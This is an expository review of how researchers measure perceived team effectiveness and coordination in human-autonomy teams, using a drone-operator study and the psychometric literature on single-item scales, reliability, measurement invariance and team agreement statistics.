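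The missing answers make the averages even harder to interpret. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people skipped the question because they did not perceive any coordination. If so, the averages come disproportionately from people who did. For example, if eight of the 41 participants skipped the question for one version and would all have answered 1, an average of 3.3 among the rest would fall to about 2.9 for the whole group. The true effect could be smaller or larger, since nobody asked the participants why they skipped the question.

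The researchers offer several explanations for the lack of variation. The drones may still have felt like tools, a single question may not have been enough to diagnose coordination, and measures written for human teams may not be adequate for teams that include machines. The study has no second measure of coordination that could help to choose between these explanations.

Another, simpler possibility is that coordination barely differed between the four versions. The drones flew their routes by themselves in all of them, and only who labelled the photographs changed. Nothing in the description suggests that a drone slowed down or held back its events when the operator fell behind, so there may have been little coordination to rate in any version.

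The flat averages would count against the coordination question only if separate evidence showed that coordination had changed. Simulator data might have shown this, such as the delay between a drone's photograph and the operator's confirmation, or the number of events waiting for a decision at any moment. The veto version would have needed a different measure, because its events did not wait for the operator.

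### Later papers on the same missions

Two other papers examine trust in the same four versions. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, which helped build the simulator, lists them and the original paper as publications from one project, so they cannot count as independent confirmation.

Carmody, Ficke and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)*, studied how trust changed as people moved from one version to another. Trust rose most when they moved from advice to consent, the same pair that differed most in the effectiveness ratings. The most common themes in participants' explanations included errors and false alarms they believed the drones had made. This fits the comments from people who thought consent was more accurate than advice, although the drones were equally reliable in both.

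Ficke (2023), in *The Examination of Factors that Influence Trust in a Multi-Agent Team Context*, analysed 188 missions by 47 people. Ficke apparently kept the six outliers, since 47 is the original 49 minus the two people with limited English. Ficke found lower trust with advice and consent, whereas Rebensky and colleagues had found no significant difference in trust ratings. The outliers may explain the disagreement, since Rebensky and colleagues had excluded them partly for their unusual trust scores, but the two analyses also used different statistical methods. If Ficke's result is right, consent had the highest rating for assistance but relatively low trust, so one rating could not have replaced the other.

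Ficke also found that trust and mission performance rose together. Rebensky and colleagues did not publish the equivalent analysis for effectiveness. They compared averages for the four versions, which cannot show whether operators who identified more targets also gave higher ratings. They offer their raw data to other researchers, who could test this directly, ideally with the unreported answers to the question about the team.

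## What can a single-question measure show, and what can it not?

Rebensky and colleagues measured effectiveness and coordination with one question each, so each answer had to represent the whole construct. Psychologists and marketing researchers have argued for decades about when one question is enough. Most of their evidence concerns jobs and advertisements rather than machines, but the statistical arguments apply to any rating.

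### The case for asking only one question

Brevity matters most in experiments that repeat a task. If operators fly four missions and rate six constructs after each, five-item scales require 120 answers from each person and single items require 24. Long questionnaires also lower the quality of answers. One estimate for online surveys puts careless answering at 10% with 117 items and 1% with 33. A researcher who wants a rating during a mission, while a decision is still fresh, can hardly ask more than one or two questions.

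Using a single item was nevertheless long considered one of the surest ways to get a paper rejected, according to Allen, Iliescu and Greiff (2022) in *Single Item Measures in Psychological Science*. They argue that the growing use of large panel surveys makes it more important than ever to check the validity and reliability of such measures. Wanous, Reichers and Hudy argued in 1997 that reviewers should judge whether a single item suits the particular research instead of treating it as a fatal flaw (quoted in Fuchs and Diamantopoulos, 2009). Fuchs and Diamantopoulos add that management researchers had little guidance on how to make that judgement.

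The argument against using a single question is that several questions let a researcher cover more of a broad construct, get finer scores, check whether the answers agree, and see which aspect of the work people were unhappy with.

### When is a construct concrete enough?

Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007), in *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs*, argue that one item is enough if people can easily and uniformly imagine both the object they are rating and the attribute they are rating it on. Liking for an advertisement passes this test. Job satisfaction fails because a job has many parts, such as duties, co-workers and a supervisor, and people differ in which of them they have in mind. Service quality fails because the attribute has several components, including reliability and responsiveness.

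To test their argument, Bergkvist and Rossiter had 92 business students rate four advertisements and the brands in them. They calculated how strongly attitude to the advertisement correlated with attitude to the brand, using either three items or one for each attitude.

| Advertised product | Three items for each attitude | One item for each attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | .80 | .74 |
| Coffee | .75 | .73 |
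| Pension plan | .72 | .60 |
| Jeans | .65 | .68 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Bergkvist and Rossiter recommended single items for constructs of this kind. But each comparison used only 55 to 86 students, because the researchers left out those for whom a product was irrelevant. With so few students, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the measures are equally good.

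In *Guidelines for choosing between multi-item and single-item scales for construct measurement*, Diamantopoulos, Sarstedt and colleagues (2012) also object that the significance test was designed for correlations from two separate groups, whereas both correlations came from the same students. They repeated the study with 520 students and a more suitable test. For three of the four products, each item about the advertisement, used alone, predicted attitude to the brand significantly worse than the full scale did.

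How well a single question worked also depended on what people were rating. When Diamantopoulos and colleagues asked consumers about four car brands, one question, about how enjoyable the car was, predicted liking about as well as the full scale for two brands and clearly worse for the other two. A question that works well for one autonomous agent may likewise work poorly for another.

Diamantopoulos and colleagues then simulated 181,758 data sets. The full scale predicted significantly better in 59.9% of them and the single item in 14.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. These percentages depend on the mix of conditions simulated, so they are not the odds for a real study. A more informative result is that the full scale predicted significantly better 77% of the time when its items correlated weakly with one another (0.20) and 47% of the time when they correlated strongly (0.90),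 because extra items add less when they nearly repeat the first.

Their guidelines also suggest that a single item may be acceptable with fewer than 50 people, because the scale's advantage shrank in small samples. Many experiments on human-autonomy teams are that small, including the drone study, which had 41 participants. However, a small sample also makes it harder to detect a difference between a good measure and a poor one, so a tie may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal the difference.

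More favourable evidence comes from a project that tested single-item measures of 91 workplace constructs. *Single-Item Measures Are Better Than You Think*, a summary of the project, reports that most performed well. The project compared how strongly a single item and a longer scale for the same construct correlated with another construct. Across 273 comparisons, the two did about equally well in 81%, the scale did better in about 12%, and the single item did better in about 7%. On average, the single item's correlation was only 0.02 lower, although the gap varied widely between constructs.

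The project's researchers also asked 103 experts how broad each construct was. Breadth had no detectable relationship with how well the single items performed, which is evidence against the rule that only narrow constructs can be measured with one question. But the researchers had excluded constructs that the literature defines inconsistently, and they might well have excluded team effectiveness for that reason.

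Fisher, Matthews and Gibbons (2016) had more mixed results in *Developing and investigating the use of single-item measures in organizational research*. They evaluated 37 items for 18 constructs and judged 11 acceptable, 14 usable with caution and 12 unsuitable. So specialists looking for good single items rejected about a third of their candidates. Experimenters who write a question for one study usually have no such evidence about it.

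### How random error hides a relationship

Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that operators' judgements of effectiveness and their teams' performance truly correlate at 0.50. If the rating has a reliability of 0.60 and the performance score 0.80, a study will on average find

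0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.35

A correlation of 0.50 means one variable accounts for 25% of the variation in the other, while 0.35 means about 12%. A researcher could conclude from a weak correlation that operators judge their teams poorly, when much of the weakness comes from the measures. The performance score also weakens the correlation, because one short mission is a small sample of what a team can do.

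Attenuation also makes a relationship harder to detect. A study of 40 people has about a 92% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50 if it measures both variables perfectly, but about a 59% chance with the reliabilities above. To have an 80% chance, a study would need about 29 people if its measures were perfect and about 63 with those reliabilities.

Adding items reduces random error because mistakes in one direction tend to cancel mistakes in the other. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a scale made of parallel items, which measure the same thing equally well and have unrelated errors. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is the reliability of each one, then

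reliability of the scale = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Three items with a reliability of 0.50 each therefore give

3 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75

In practice, adjacent questions often have related errors. An operator who is annoyed by the last minute of a mission may give lower ratings on all three. Bergkvist and Rossiter cite a calculation by Drolet and Morrison in which two items whose errors correlate at 0.60 carry only as much information as 1.25 independent items. Even an unlimited number of such items would carry only as much as 1.67 independent ones. If the errors in the three-item example had this correlation, the scale's reliability would be about 0.58 instead of 0.75.

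Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency, would not reveal this problem because it rises when answers to different items agree, whatever the reason. In the example with related errors, alpha would be about 0.92, although the true reliability is 0.58. Critics of single items are right that researchers cannot calculate alpha for them, but a high alpha may only show that a questionnaire's three items are nearly the same question.

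### One operator's rating and the average of forty

Leertouwer and Schuurman (2025), in *Reliability for single item measures*, define reliability as one minus the error variance divided by the total variance of the scores. Rearranging this gives the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the random error in points on the rating scale:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

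With a standard deviation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.60, it is

0.9 × √0.40 ≈ 0.57

One person's rating could therefore easily be half a point too high or too low. A change between two missions contains the errors of both ratings, so its standard error is 0.57 × √2, or about 0.80. A half-point rise in an operator's rating on a sliding scale is smaller than this standard error. On an ordinary five-point question, the smallest possible change is one point, and even that could easily be chance.

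Averaging the change across 40 operators reduces its random measurement error to 0.80 ÷ √40, or about 0.13. Operators also differ in how much they truly prefer one version of a system to another, which adds some uncertainty. But even if each operator's two ratings were unrelated, the standard error of the average change would be only about 0.20, so an average difference of half a point would be good evidence that the group rated the versions differently. One question was enough to find a gap between the advice and consent versions in the drone study, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which operators need more training.

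Averaging reduces only random error. If all 40 operators take "effective" to mean "easy to use", their average will be a precise measure of perceived ease of use rather than perceived team effectiveness.

A question's reliability also depends on who answers it. If the standard error stays at 0.57 but a more uniform group gives ratings with a standard deviation of 0.7, reliability falls from 0.60 to about 0.34. A reliability estimate from a mixed sample of students may therefore be too high for a crew of similarly trained operators.

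### Estimating the reliability of one question

The traditional way to estimate the reliability of a single item is to ask the question again later and see how closely the answers agree. This assumes that what people are rating has not changed. The project on 91 workplace items repeated its questions after a day, two weeks or a month, and 94% of the estimates reached 0.40, the conventional minimum for "fair". Working conditions often stay much the same for a month, but two missions can go very differently. If the second goes worse, an accurate operator will rate it lower, and the difference will count as measurement error.

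Leertouwer and Schuurman describe a way to avoid this, which is to repeat the question in the same questionnaire after a few other items. The error variance is then half the average squared difference between the two answers. Suppose that 28 of 40 operators give the same answer twice and 12 change theirs by one point. The average squared difference is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30, so the error variance is 0.15. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the total variance is 0.81, and

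reliability = 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.81

This method assumes that people don't remember their first answer or try to match it, which is doubtful with five options and less than a minute between answers. If six of the 12 people who would have changed their answer instead repeated their first one from memory, the estimate would rise to about 0.91 even though the question was no better.

With many ratings from each person, researchers can use a statistical model instead. The model treats an influence as error if it affects only one rating and doesn't carry over to the next. In Leertouwer and Schuurman's example, enjoying a film in the afternoon may still raise a person's enthusiasm in the evening, whereas a slip of the finger affects one answer. But a real change that fades quickly, such as the lift from eating a cookie, also counts as error, so the model tends to underestimate reliability. The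 model is poorly suited to mission ratings because one good mission need not make the next one good, and four missions provide far too few ratings.

Another method works backwards from attenuation. People answer both the single question and an established scale for the same construct, and the researcher calculates how reliable the question must be to produce the correlation between them:

reliability of the question = observed correlation² ÷ (reliability of the scale × true correlation²)

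The researcher has to assume a value for the true correlation. Across 17 studies with 7,682 people, single questions about overall job satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.63 with longer scales. If the scales' reliability was 0.88 and the question and the scales measured exactly the same thing (a true correlation of 1), the question's reliability was

0.63² ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.45

If the true correlation was 0.90, the estimate rises to about 0.56. Researchers call the estimate for a perfect correlation a minimum, because no correlation can exceed 1. *Estimating the Reliability of a Single-Item Measure* reports an average minimum of 0.57 for questions on job satisfaction and taking part in decisions.

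These figures are minimums only if the errors in the question and the scale are unrelated. If a good mood raises both ratings, it also raises their correlation and makes the question look more reliable than it is. Estimates can also differ greatly between similar questions. Among 562 staff at two Canadian colleges, the estimate was 0.45 for a question about job satisfaction and 0.21 for one about job dissatisfaction.

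Job satisfaction is the main example in this research, but Bergkvist and Rossiter consider it too abstract for a single item. The two best-known defences of single items therefore conflict on one of the most familiar cases. *A caveat on using single‐item versus multiple‐item scales* applied the attenuation method to people's belief in a just world. It partly supports Bergkvist and Rossiter's view, because it favours single items for homogeneous constructs but not for relatively complex ones.

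A reliability estimate is only part of the evidence for a single-question measure. *Reliability and validity of a single-item measure of job satisfaction* (2005), a survey of 745 public employees, combined the attenuation method with checks on how the question related to other measures and to people's intention to leave their jobs. Researchers could do the same for perceived effectiveness in human-autonomy teams, but they would need a sound longer scale to compare the question with. Few have tried, perhaps because of the lack of suitable metrics that Strybel and colleagues complained about, although newer questionnaires for human-AI teams may make this easier.

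### Coarse answers, ceilings and null results

A five-point question allows five scores, while the sum of three such questions allows 13. The finer score helps only if people can make finer distinctions. Bergkvist and Rossiter compared measures with seven and 19 possible scores and found no clear benefit from having more. But Diamantopoulos and colleagues note that combined scores tend to be less lopsided, which allows stronger correlations with other measures.

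Lopsided ratings are a particular problem when most people choose the top answer, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose that 28 of 40 operators rate one version of a system 5 out of 5 and the other 12 rate it 4, for an average of 4.7. If everyone's opinion of a second version is the equivalent of a full point higher, only those 12 can show the improvement, so the average rises by 0.3 instead of 1. In the drone study, the effectiveness ratings had room to rise, but the coordination ratings had much less if that question really had a four-point scale.

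Averaging also treats ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers. If everyone rates one version 4, while half rate another version 3 and half rate it 5, both average 4.0. But the gap between 4 and 5 ("extremely effective") may be larger or smaller than the gap between 3 and 4. If it is larger, the second version has the higher average opinion, and if it is smaller, the first does. The ratings alone don't show which gap is larger, and adding more items with the same answer options doesn't help, though a researcher can at least report how many people chose each answer.

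A null result on one item is hard to interpret. The versions being compared may not have differed, or random error may have hidden a difference. Ratings may already have been at the top of the scale, with no room to rise. Or some people may have given higher ratings because of one aspect of the work while others gave lower ratings because of another, so the changes cancelled out. With several items on different aspects, a researcher could see whether some ratings rose while others fell.

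A larger sample can rule out a large difference in the average rating, but it cannot show that the rating would have changed if the construct itself had changed. Researchers could test this by including a version in which they deliberately make coordination worse. If ratings of coordination do not fall in that version, stable ratings across the other versions are weak evidence that coordination stayed the same.

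### Effectiveness is easier to ask about than coordination

The drone study's post-mission question, about how effective the team was in completing the mission, comes close to passing Bergkvist and Rossiter's test. It concerns one team and one mission that has just ended, and it specifies effectiveness at what. Operators will probably all imagine the same thing if the mission has one goal and everyone learns whether the team reached it. The drone mission had two goals and apparently no feedback, so one operator could have rated the team on the labels and another on the route. "Your team" is also ambiguous, since some operators may have judged only the drones.

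Two of the 91 workplace items suggest that wording can help an item match its construct. People judged how well each item matched the definition of its construct. An item stating only that the meetings a person attended were effective scored 0.74 out of 1, the second-lowest score. An item about effective leaders, which adds that the supervisor helped the person do the job well, scored 0.92. The two constructs differ in other ways, so the difference in scores may not be due to wording, but a question about a team could also name the result that counts as success.

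When teams have a clear goal and get feedback, one question is a reasonable way to compare groups' average opinions of how well their teams did. It is not enough to cover all three of Hackman's criteria, because a person can be pleased with the map but never want to use the drones again, and a single rating cannot record both opinions.

Coordination is harder to capture because it consists of many events, and a team can handle some well and others badly. Suppose the timing is poor because the drones send alerts in bursts and the operator falls behind, but the sequencing is good because the operator then deals with the most urgent targets first. The operator might give a 3 as a compromise, or a 2 or a 4 depending on which they remember better. Operators also see only part of what happens, so they may not know that two drones searched the same street while nobody covered the next one.

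Team members may notice different things depending on their role. In *How Personality and Communication Patterns Affect Online ad-hoc Teams Under Pressure*, Vinella, Odo and colleagues (2022) paired 120 online workers in a game where one player had the map of a maze and the other had to walk through it and defuse a bomb. They found links between players' roles, how they communicated and how they perceived the quality of the collaboration. If two teammates rate coordination differently, each may be accurately describing a different part of it.

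Researchers can study what a general question means to the people who answer it. In *What does a single-item measure of job stressfulness assess?*, Houdmont, Jachens and Randall (2019) asked 55 full-time workers to rate how stressful their jobs were in general and studied the frames of reference behind the ratings. Interviews could similarly show whether drone operators think of alerts, workload or the final map when they rate coordination.

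Even a short list of reasons for not answering would help. In one study of the 91 workplace items, people who could not answer a question could choose a reason, such as that it did not apply to them or made no sense. For any given item, no more than about 6% said it did not apply. In the drone study, such a list might have shown why so many more people skipped the coordination question.

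## Do coordination questions written for human teams work when a teammate is a machine?

The coordination question in the drone study came from a survey that Mathieu and colleagues wrote for human teams and tested only on them. Their evidence cannot show that the question works for one operator and four drones, and both its wording and the way researchers turn individual answers into a team score give reasons to doubt that it does.

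### Ten processes and fifty questions

The survey follows a taxonomy that Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro published in 2001, which sorts ten team processes into three groups. Transition processes, which take place before and between periods of work, are analysing the mission, setting goals and planning. Action processes, which take place during the work, are monitoring progress, monitoring resources and surroundings, backing up teammates, and coordination. Interpersonal processes, which continue throughout, are handling conflict, building motivation and managing emotions. The definition of coordination as the timing and sequencing of interdependent actions comes from this taxonomy, according to the UC San Diego Department of Psychiatry's *Coordination*.

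Mathieu and colleagues wrote five items for each process. Each item completes the question "To what extent does our team actively work to", and people answer from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent). A 30-item form keeps three items for each process, and a 10-item form keeps one.

To check the wording, the researchers asked 75 academics to sort the 50 items into the ten processes. On average, 82% of them matched a coordination item to its intended process. The researchers then analysed answers from 714 teams, including grocery store staff, aviation production crews and students in a simulated space flight. The coordination scales had alphas between .86 and .94. The model with ten processes in three groups fitted the data fairly well, although the 50-item form met only one of the researchers' two standards for fit.

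However, the processes were hard to tell apart. Across all 714 teams, the estimated correlation between action and interpersonal processes was 0.97. Teams that coordinate well may also handle conflict well, or people may answer every item from one general impression of the team. Mathieu and colleagues note that correlations between processes were substantially lower in two earlier studies that used trained observers or coders, which suggests that general impressions explain at least part of the overlap.

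### What one item leaves out

The five coordination items are about communicating well, integrating work smoothly, coordinating activities with one another, re-establishing coordination when things go wrong, and having work ready when others need it. Rebensky and colleagues used the third, which Mathieu and colleagues also chose for their 10-item form. But that form combines its items into scores for the three groups of processes, with no separate score for coordination, and its developers warn that one or two items are unlikely to cover a single process thoroughly.

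The item that Rebensky and colleagues used is the most general of the five and nearly repeats the construct's name, so an operator who has never thought about coordinating with a drone must decide what that involves. The item about having work ready is more concrete, because an operator can judge whether photographs arrived at a manageable pace. The item about re-establishing coordination would have led operators to consider what happened after a drone missed a target.

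Some of the five items fit the drone mission poorly, so using all of them would not have solved the problem. The drones sent alerts and suggestions, and the operator confirmed labels, so it is unclear what "communicate well with each other" would mean. Dropping that item changes the scale, so the published reliability no longer applies.

### Five items in a team of two people and an agent

Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, used items from the same survey in 19 teams, each with two students and a pre-programmed agent. The teams studied past crime records for Denver and placed 24 markers on a shared map to show where to send crime-prevention resources. The two students had access to different records and talked by video call. The agent placed half of the markers. It explained its choices and indicated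 how certain it was in only some rounds. The researchers also varied its reliability.

After each of eight rounds, the students answered five items, one each on coordination, conflict management, goal monitoring, strategy and cohesion. The researchers averaged them into one score with an alpha of 0.93. If the items varied by similar amounts, an alpha that high implies an average correlation between them of about 0.73:

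0.93 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.93) ≈ 0.73

That alpha is high for items about five different processes. As in the human teams, it could mean that the processes rose and fell together or that people answered from a general impression. Either way, the score reflects teamwork in general, and its alpha provides no evidence about the coordination item used alone.

The score was 0.15 points lower when the agent gave no explanations (p = .001), but did not change detectably with the agent's reliability. The students' ratings of performance fell by about one point on a 20-point scale when the agent was less reliable (p = .005), but did not change detectably when it gave no explanations. So the students apparently distinguished how the team worked from how well it did, which is encouraging for using process items in teams with a machine.

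It is less clear whom the students were rating. Trust in the human teammate also fell slightly when the agent gave no explanations (p = .012), although the researchers had changed only the agent. The missing explanations may have made it harder for the two students to talk to each other, and the lower teamwork score may reflect that difficulty. An operator working alone with four drones has no human teammate to think of when answering questions about conflict or cohesion.

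### Who is "our team", and can a drone "actively work"?

In a team of people, "our team" normally means everyone, including the person answering. A drone operator could take it to mean the operator and all four drones, or only the drones. Operators who think of the drones as equipment may see no team at all. In the three-member teams that Eloy and colleagues studied, "our team" could also mean just the two people. People could rate the same mission differently depending on how they read the phrase.

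"Actively work to" causes a different problem, because it implies effort and intention. Suppose an engineer programs a drone to hold its alerts until the operator is free, and its timing is perfect. After seeing the same coordination, one operator might answer 5 because the timing was excellent, while another might answer 1 because the drone was following its program and made no effort. The wording could even penalise good design, since well-designed coordination may take less effort and so leave less to report. Experienced human crews raise a similar problem because they can often coordinate without discussing it, but their members can say whether they were trying.

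The phrase "with one another" implies that teammates adjust to each other. If the operator adapts to the drones but they never adapt in return, a respondent could honestly choose any rating on the scale.

These ambiguities also make skipped answers hard to interpret, and the drone study had many. The operator may believe that machines can't coordinate at all, that these particular drones had nothing to coordinate, or that the question makes no sense. Researchers could reasonably score a skipped answer as a 1 if the operator saw no coordination, but not if the operator found the question meaningless and so gave no rating.

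### Can researchers compare human and machine teammates?

Some experiments replace a human teammate with a machine and compare the ratings. This requires measurement invariance, which means that a scale works the same way in both groups. A simple model of one item shows why:

rating = starting point + slope × actual coordination + random error

Suppose that coordination is equally good in both kinds of team, at 3 on a common scale. With human teammates, the starting point is 0 and the slope is 1, so the average rating is 3. With machines, people take off half a point because a machine doesn't "work" at anything, which lowers the starting point to −0.5 and the average rating to 2.5. A researcher who compares the averages will wrongly conclude that the machine teams coordinate worse. The slope can differ too. If it is 0.6 for machines, a one-point improvement in coordination raises their rating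 by only 0.6.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. They check first that the same items group together in both kinds of team, then that the items' slopes match, and finally that their starting points match. Comparing average scores requires all three, but comparing how strongly scores relate to something else, such as performance, requires only the first two. Researchers cannot run these tests on a single item, because there are no other items to show whether its slope or starting point differs between the two kinds of team.

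The tests also need many teams. Mathieu and colleagues had four sets of 95 to 379 teams and judged each too small to test their full model item by item. A test of one scale would need fewer teams, but in a study with one operator per team, each additional team requires another participant, and the drone study had 41.

High alphas for the agent and human versions of a scale do not show that their scores are comparable. Eloy and colleagues measured trust in the agent with four items, and trust in the human teammate with the same items reworded. The alphas were 0.88 and 0.91, so the items agreed well within each set, but a 4 for the agent may not mean as much trust as a 4 for the person. They avoided this problem in their main analysis by testing separately how each score changed with the agent's behaviour.

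Comparing versions of the same agent is safer, since the same people answer the same item about the same kind of teammate. Still, in the drone study, the drones' share of the labelling differed between versions, so the meaning of "our team" may have differed too.

People's standards can also shift over time. Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, warn about "beta change", in which the rating scale stretches or shrinks because people have a new point of reference. For example, operators who have just flown with a very good agent may give the next one a 3 when they would earlier have given it a 4. Researchers can look for this in the slopes, but again only if they have several items.

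Researchers disagree about whether machines need their own questionnaires. Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert reviewed both sides of this debate for ratings of trustworthiness and see no compelling reason to prefer one kind of measure for a particular agent until there is evidence for it. However, *Mortal vs. Machine*, which presents a scale for comparing trust in humans and robots, leaves out benevolence, a common part of trust questionnaires, because current robots cannot show genuine goodwill and because the existing items led many people to drop out.

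The same approach could work for coordination. Researchers could keep items that apply to both people and machines, such as whether actions came at the right time, and drop items about trying to coordinate. The resulting scale would be narrower than the original, and researchers would still have to test it for invariance. Esterwood and colleagues are right that nobody should assume a human scale fails with machines. But reporting that people coordinate better than machines assumes that the scale works the same way for both, which also needs evidence.

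### What experts think carries over

Dell'Anna and colleagues' study of the Team Diagnostic Survey provides some evidence about which ideas from human teams make sense with machines. Besides its effectiveness measures, the survey covers 22 properties of teams, such as clear membership and shared norms. Fifty researchers discussed these properties in small groups, but only 15 then completed a questionnaire, each covering about a third of them. When the study reports that all participants considered a property important, "all participants" therefore refers to five people.

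At least three of the five considered each property important. For eight properties, all five considered it important and nobody reported trouble understanding it:

- clear membership
- interdependence
- the right team size
- diversity among members
- a clear purpose
- a purpose that matters to others
- room for members to use their own judgement
- team norms

Most of these describe how a team is set up. The experts had more trouble with statements about team processes and social matters, such as members putting in effort or sharing special knowledge. Coordination is a process, so questions about it may also be difficult. One expert wrote that "non-humans lack intrinsic motivation toward team success", and the phrase "actively work to" raises the same problem.

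The experts also asked whether a team has a property if only its human members show it, as when a person learns from a failed mission but the software does not. They all understood interdependence, but one observed that it was one-sided in the human-AI examples, where the people could do their jobs without the AI but the AI could do nothing alone. The experts rated the shepherd and dogs as more interdependent than any of the teams with AI.

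Dell'Anna and colleagues later proposed quality attributes for human-AI teams, including how much members rely on coordination mechanisms to reach their goals. This wording doesn't refer to effort or intention, so it suits a machine better. However, it covers only how much a team relies on coordination, and a team can rely heavily on coordination that works badly.

Asiala and McCarthy, of the US company Sonalysts, reviewed existing questionnaires for a planned human-AI testbed. They judged each one on its availability, its reliability and validity, and how well it suited the task and the participants. They rejected three well-tested questionnaires on healthcare teamwork because they would have had to overhaul the items and then validate the new versions. They accepted several others, often because the wording was broad enough for many tasks.

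They are right to demand revalidation, but it is also needed when the wording stays the same and the teammate changes. Broad wording makes an item easy to reuse, but doesn't show that it still measures the same thing. One item they reproduce, from a workload-sharing scale, is that nobody on the team depends on others to do their work for them. Agreement suggests that everyone in a human team does a fair share, but in a team whose drones are there to take over some of the operator's work, it may mean that the operator isn't using them.

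### From one person's answer to a team score

Even a perfectly worded question measures one person's opinion. In human teams, researchers usually average the members' answers, but first they check that the members agree, because if half of a crew rates coordination 1 and the other half rates it 5, the average of 3 matches no one's view.

The usual check is the within-group agreement index, which compares the variance of the members' answers with the variance that random answers would produce:

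agreement = 1 − observed variance ÷ expected variance

If people picked answers at random, with every option equally likely, the expected variance for a scale with *A* options would be (*A*² − 1) ÷ 12, as *Context matters* explains. For five options, this is 24 ÷ 12 = 2. Suppose that three crew members give ratings of 4, 4 and 5. Their variance is 0.33, so

agreement = 1 − 0.33 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

*The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* classes agreement values from 0.71 to 0.90 as strong. *Explorative and Exploitative Learning in Teams* treats a value that assumes people use all the response options equally as an upper limit, because they rarely do. If people choose only 3, 4 or 5, the expected variance falls to 0.67 and the same three ratings give an agreement of 0.50, which counts as weak.

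The index is also a poor guide when there are only two people. On a five-point item, two identical ratings give 1, ratings one point apart give 0.75, and ratings two points apart give 0. If both people answered at random, their ratings would be identical or one point apart 52% of the time, and so would pass the conventional cutoff of 0.70. In a team of two people and an agent, agreement on one item is therefore weak evidence that the rating describes the team.

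When only one person on a team answers the survey, variance within the team can't be computed. Mathieu and colleagues excluded any team from which they had fewer than two surveys. In a study with one operator per team, the "team" score is that operator's opinion.

Agreement within teams is not enough either, because a useful score must also show differences between teams. Mathieu and colleagues report two further statistics for this. The first is the share of all variation in ratings that lies between teams, which is also the reliability of one member's rating as a measure of the team. The second is the reliability of the average of all the members' ratings. Their results for the coordination scale were:

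| Teams | Number of teams | Agreement | Reliability of one member's rating | Reliability of the team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace, five items | 128 | .94 | .02 | .11 |
| Laboratory, five items | 379 | .94 | .17 | .40 |
| Workplace, three items | 95 | .84 | .16 | .56 |
| Laboratory, three items | 112 | .89 | .15 | .55 |

In the first row, members agreed almost perfectly, but their ratings hardly distinguished between teams because nearly all the teams were rated similarly. The column for one member's rating is the most relevant to human-autonomy teams. Even with several items and only human teammates, one person's rating was at best a weak indicator of how a team's coordination compared with other teams'.

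Ratings from single operators can still be useful. Each person in the drone study rated all four versions, so the study could show whether operators' impressions differed between versions, but not whether a second member of the same team would have shared those impressions. To find out, researchers could ask several trained observers to rate recordings of each mission and check whether the observers agree.

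### Observing coordination directly

Mathieu and colleagues suggest that observers or raters watching video may measure action processes, which include coordination, better than team members who are busy with the work. A surgeon in the middle of an operation, for example, cannot easily track the timing of the whole team. Mathieu and colleagues consider members among the best sources on interpersonal processes, and they recommend combining surveys with other measures.

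*Evaluating fluency in human–robot collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) sets out four measures of fluency, meaning how well team members' actions fit together, for robots that share a workspace with people. The measures are the time the human is idle, the time the robot is idle, the time both are active at once, and functional delay, which is the gap between one member finishing an action and the other starting the next.

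Suppose a job takes 100 seconds. A person works for the first 40, and the robot starts 5 seconds later and works for 30. After another 5 seconds, the person resumes and works for the last 20. The person is idle for 40% of the time and the robot for 70%. They never work at the same time, and functional delay is 10%. Most of the person's idle time comes from taking turns, and only a quarter comes from slow handovers. A rating of 3 for coordination would not show this breakdown, and the person probably could not have estimated it.

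Hoffman also compared the measures with the impressions of people who watched simulated interactions online. The interactions seemed less fluent when the human was idle for longer or functional delay was greater. Neither the robot's idle time nor the time the human and robot were both active was significantly related to perceived fluency. So not every measure of timing reflects something people notice, although watching a video may differ from waiting for a robot oneself.

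The measures also depend on the task. In the drone mission, the drones kept flying while the operator labelled photographs, so both were active nearly all the time, whether or not they were coordinating well. Idle time is ambiguous too, because a pause may be a frustrating wait or a welcome rest, and only the person can say which. Hoffman's fluency questionnaire can help, but the evidence for it is incomplete. HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) lists a reliability estimate and a validity test for it, but lists no test of whether its items group together as intended.

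When a team is spread out, messages can provide more information than movements. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) proposed measures for a planned crew of seven people in one vehicle who would also operate two robotic vehicles. Some of these measures use the flow of communication, meaning who contacts whom and when. They can show that every message passes through one overloaded person, which the other six may not realise. But a crew may send few messages either because its members anticipate one another's needs or because they have stopped cooperating, and asking them is a quick way to find out which.

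Huang and colleagues also considered how teams respond to perturbations, or disruptions such as a lost radio link. A researcher can cause one deliberately and time how long the team takes to work normally again. This recovery time corresponds to the survey item about re-establishing coordination when things go wrong, but operators can answer that item meaningfully only if something went wrong and they noticed. A researcher can't tell from the recovery time alone whether the operator understood the failure or was lucky. The crew's vehicles were not available for testing, and Huang and colleagues wrote that their measures still needed empirical tests.

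Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which covers the skills of working together. They assess these skills by observing pilots and judging them against behavioural markers, which are examples of good and poor practice. Matessa (2017), in *Using a Crew Resource Management Framework to Develop Human-Autonomy Teaming Measures*, adapted one system of markers to teams that include autonomous software. The adapted version covers cooperation, management, situation awareness and decision making.

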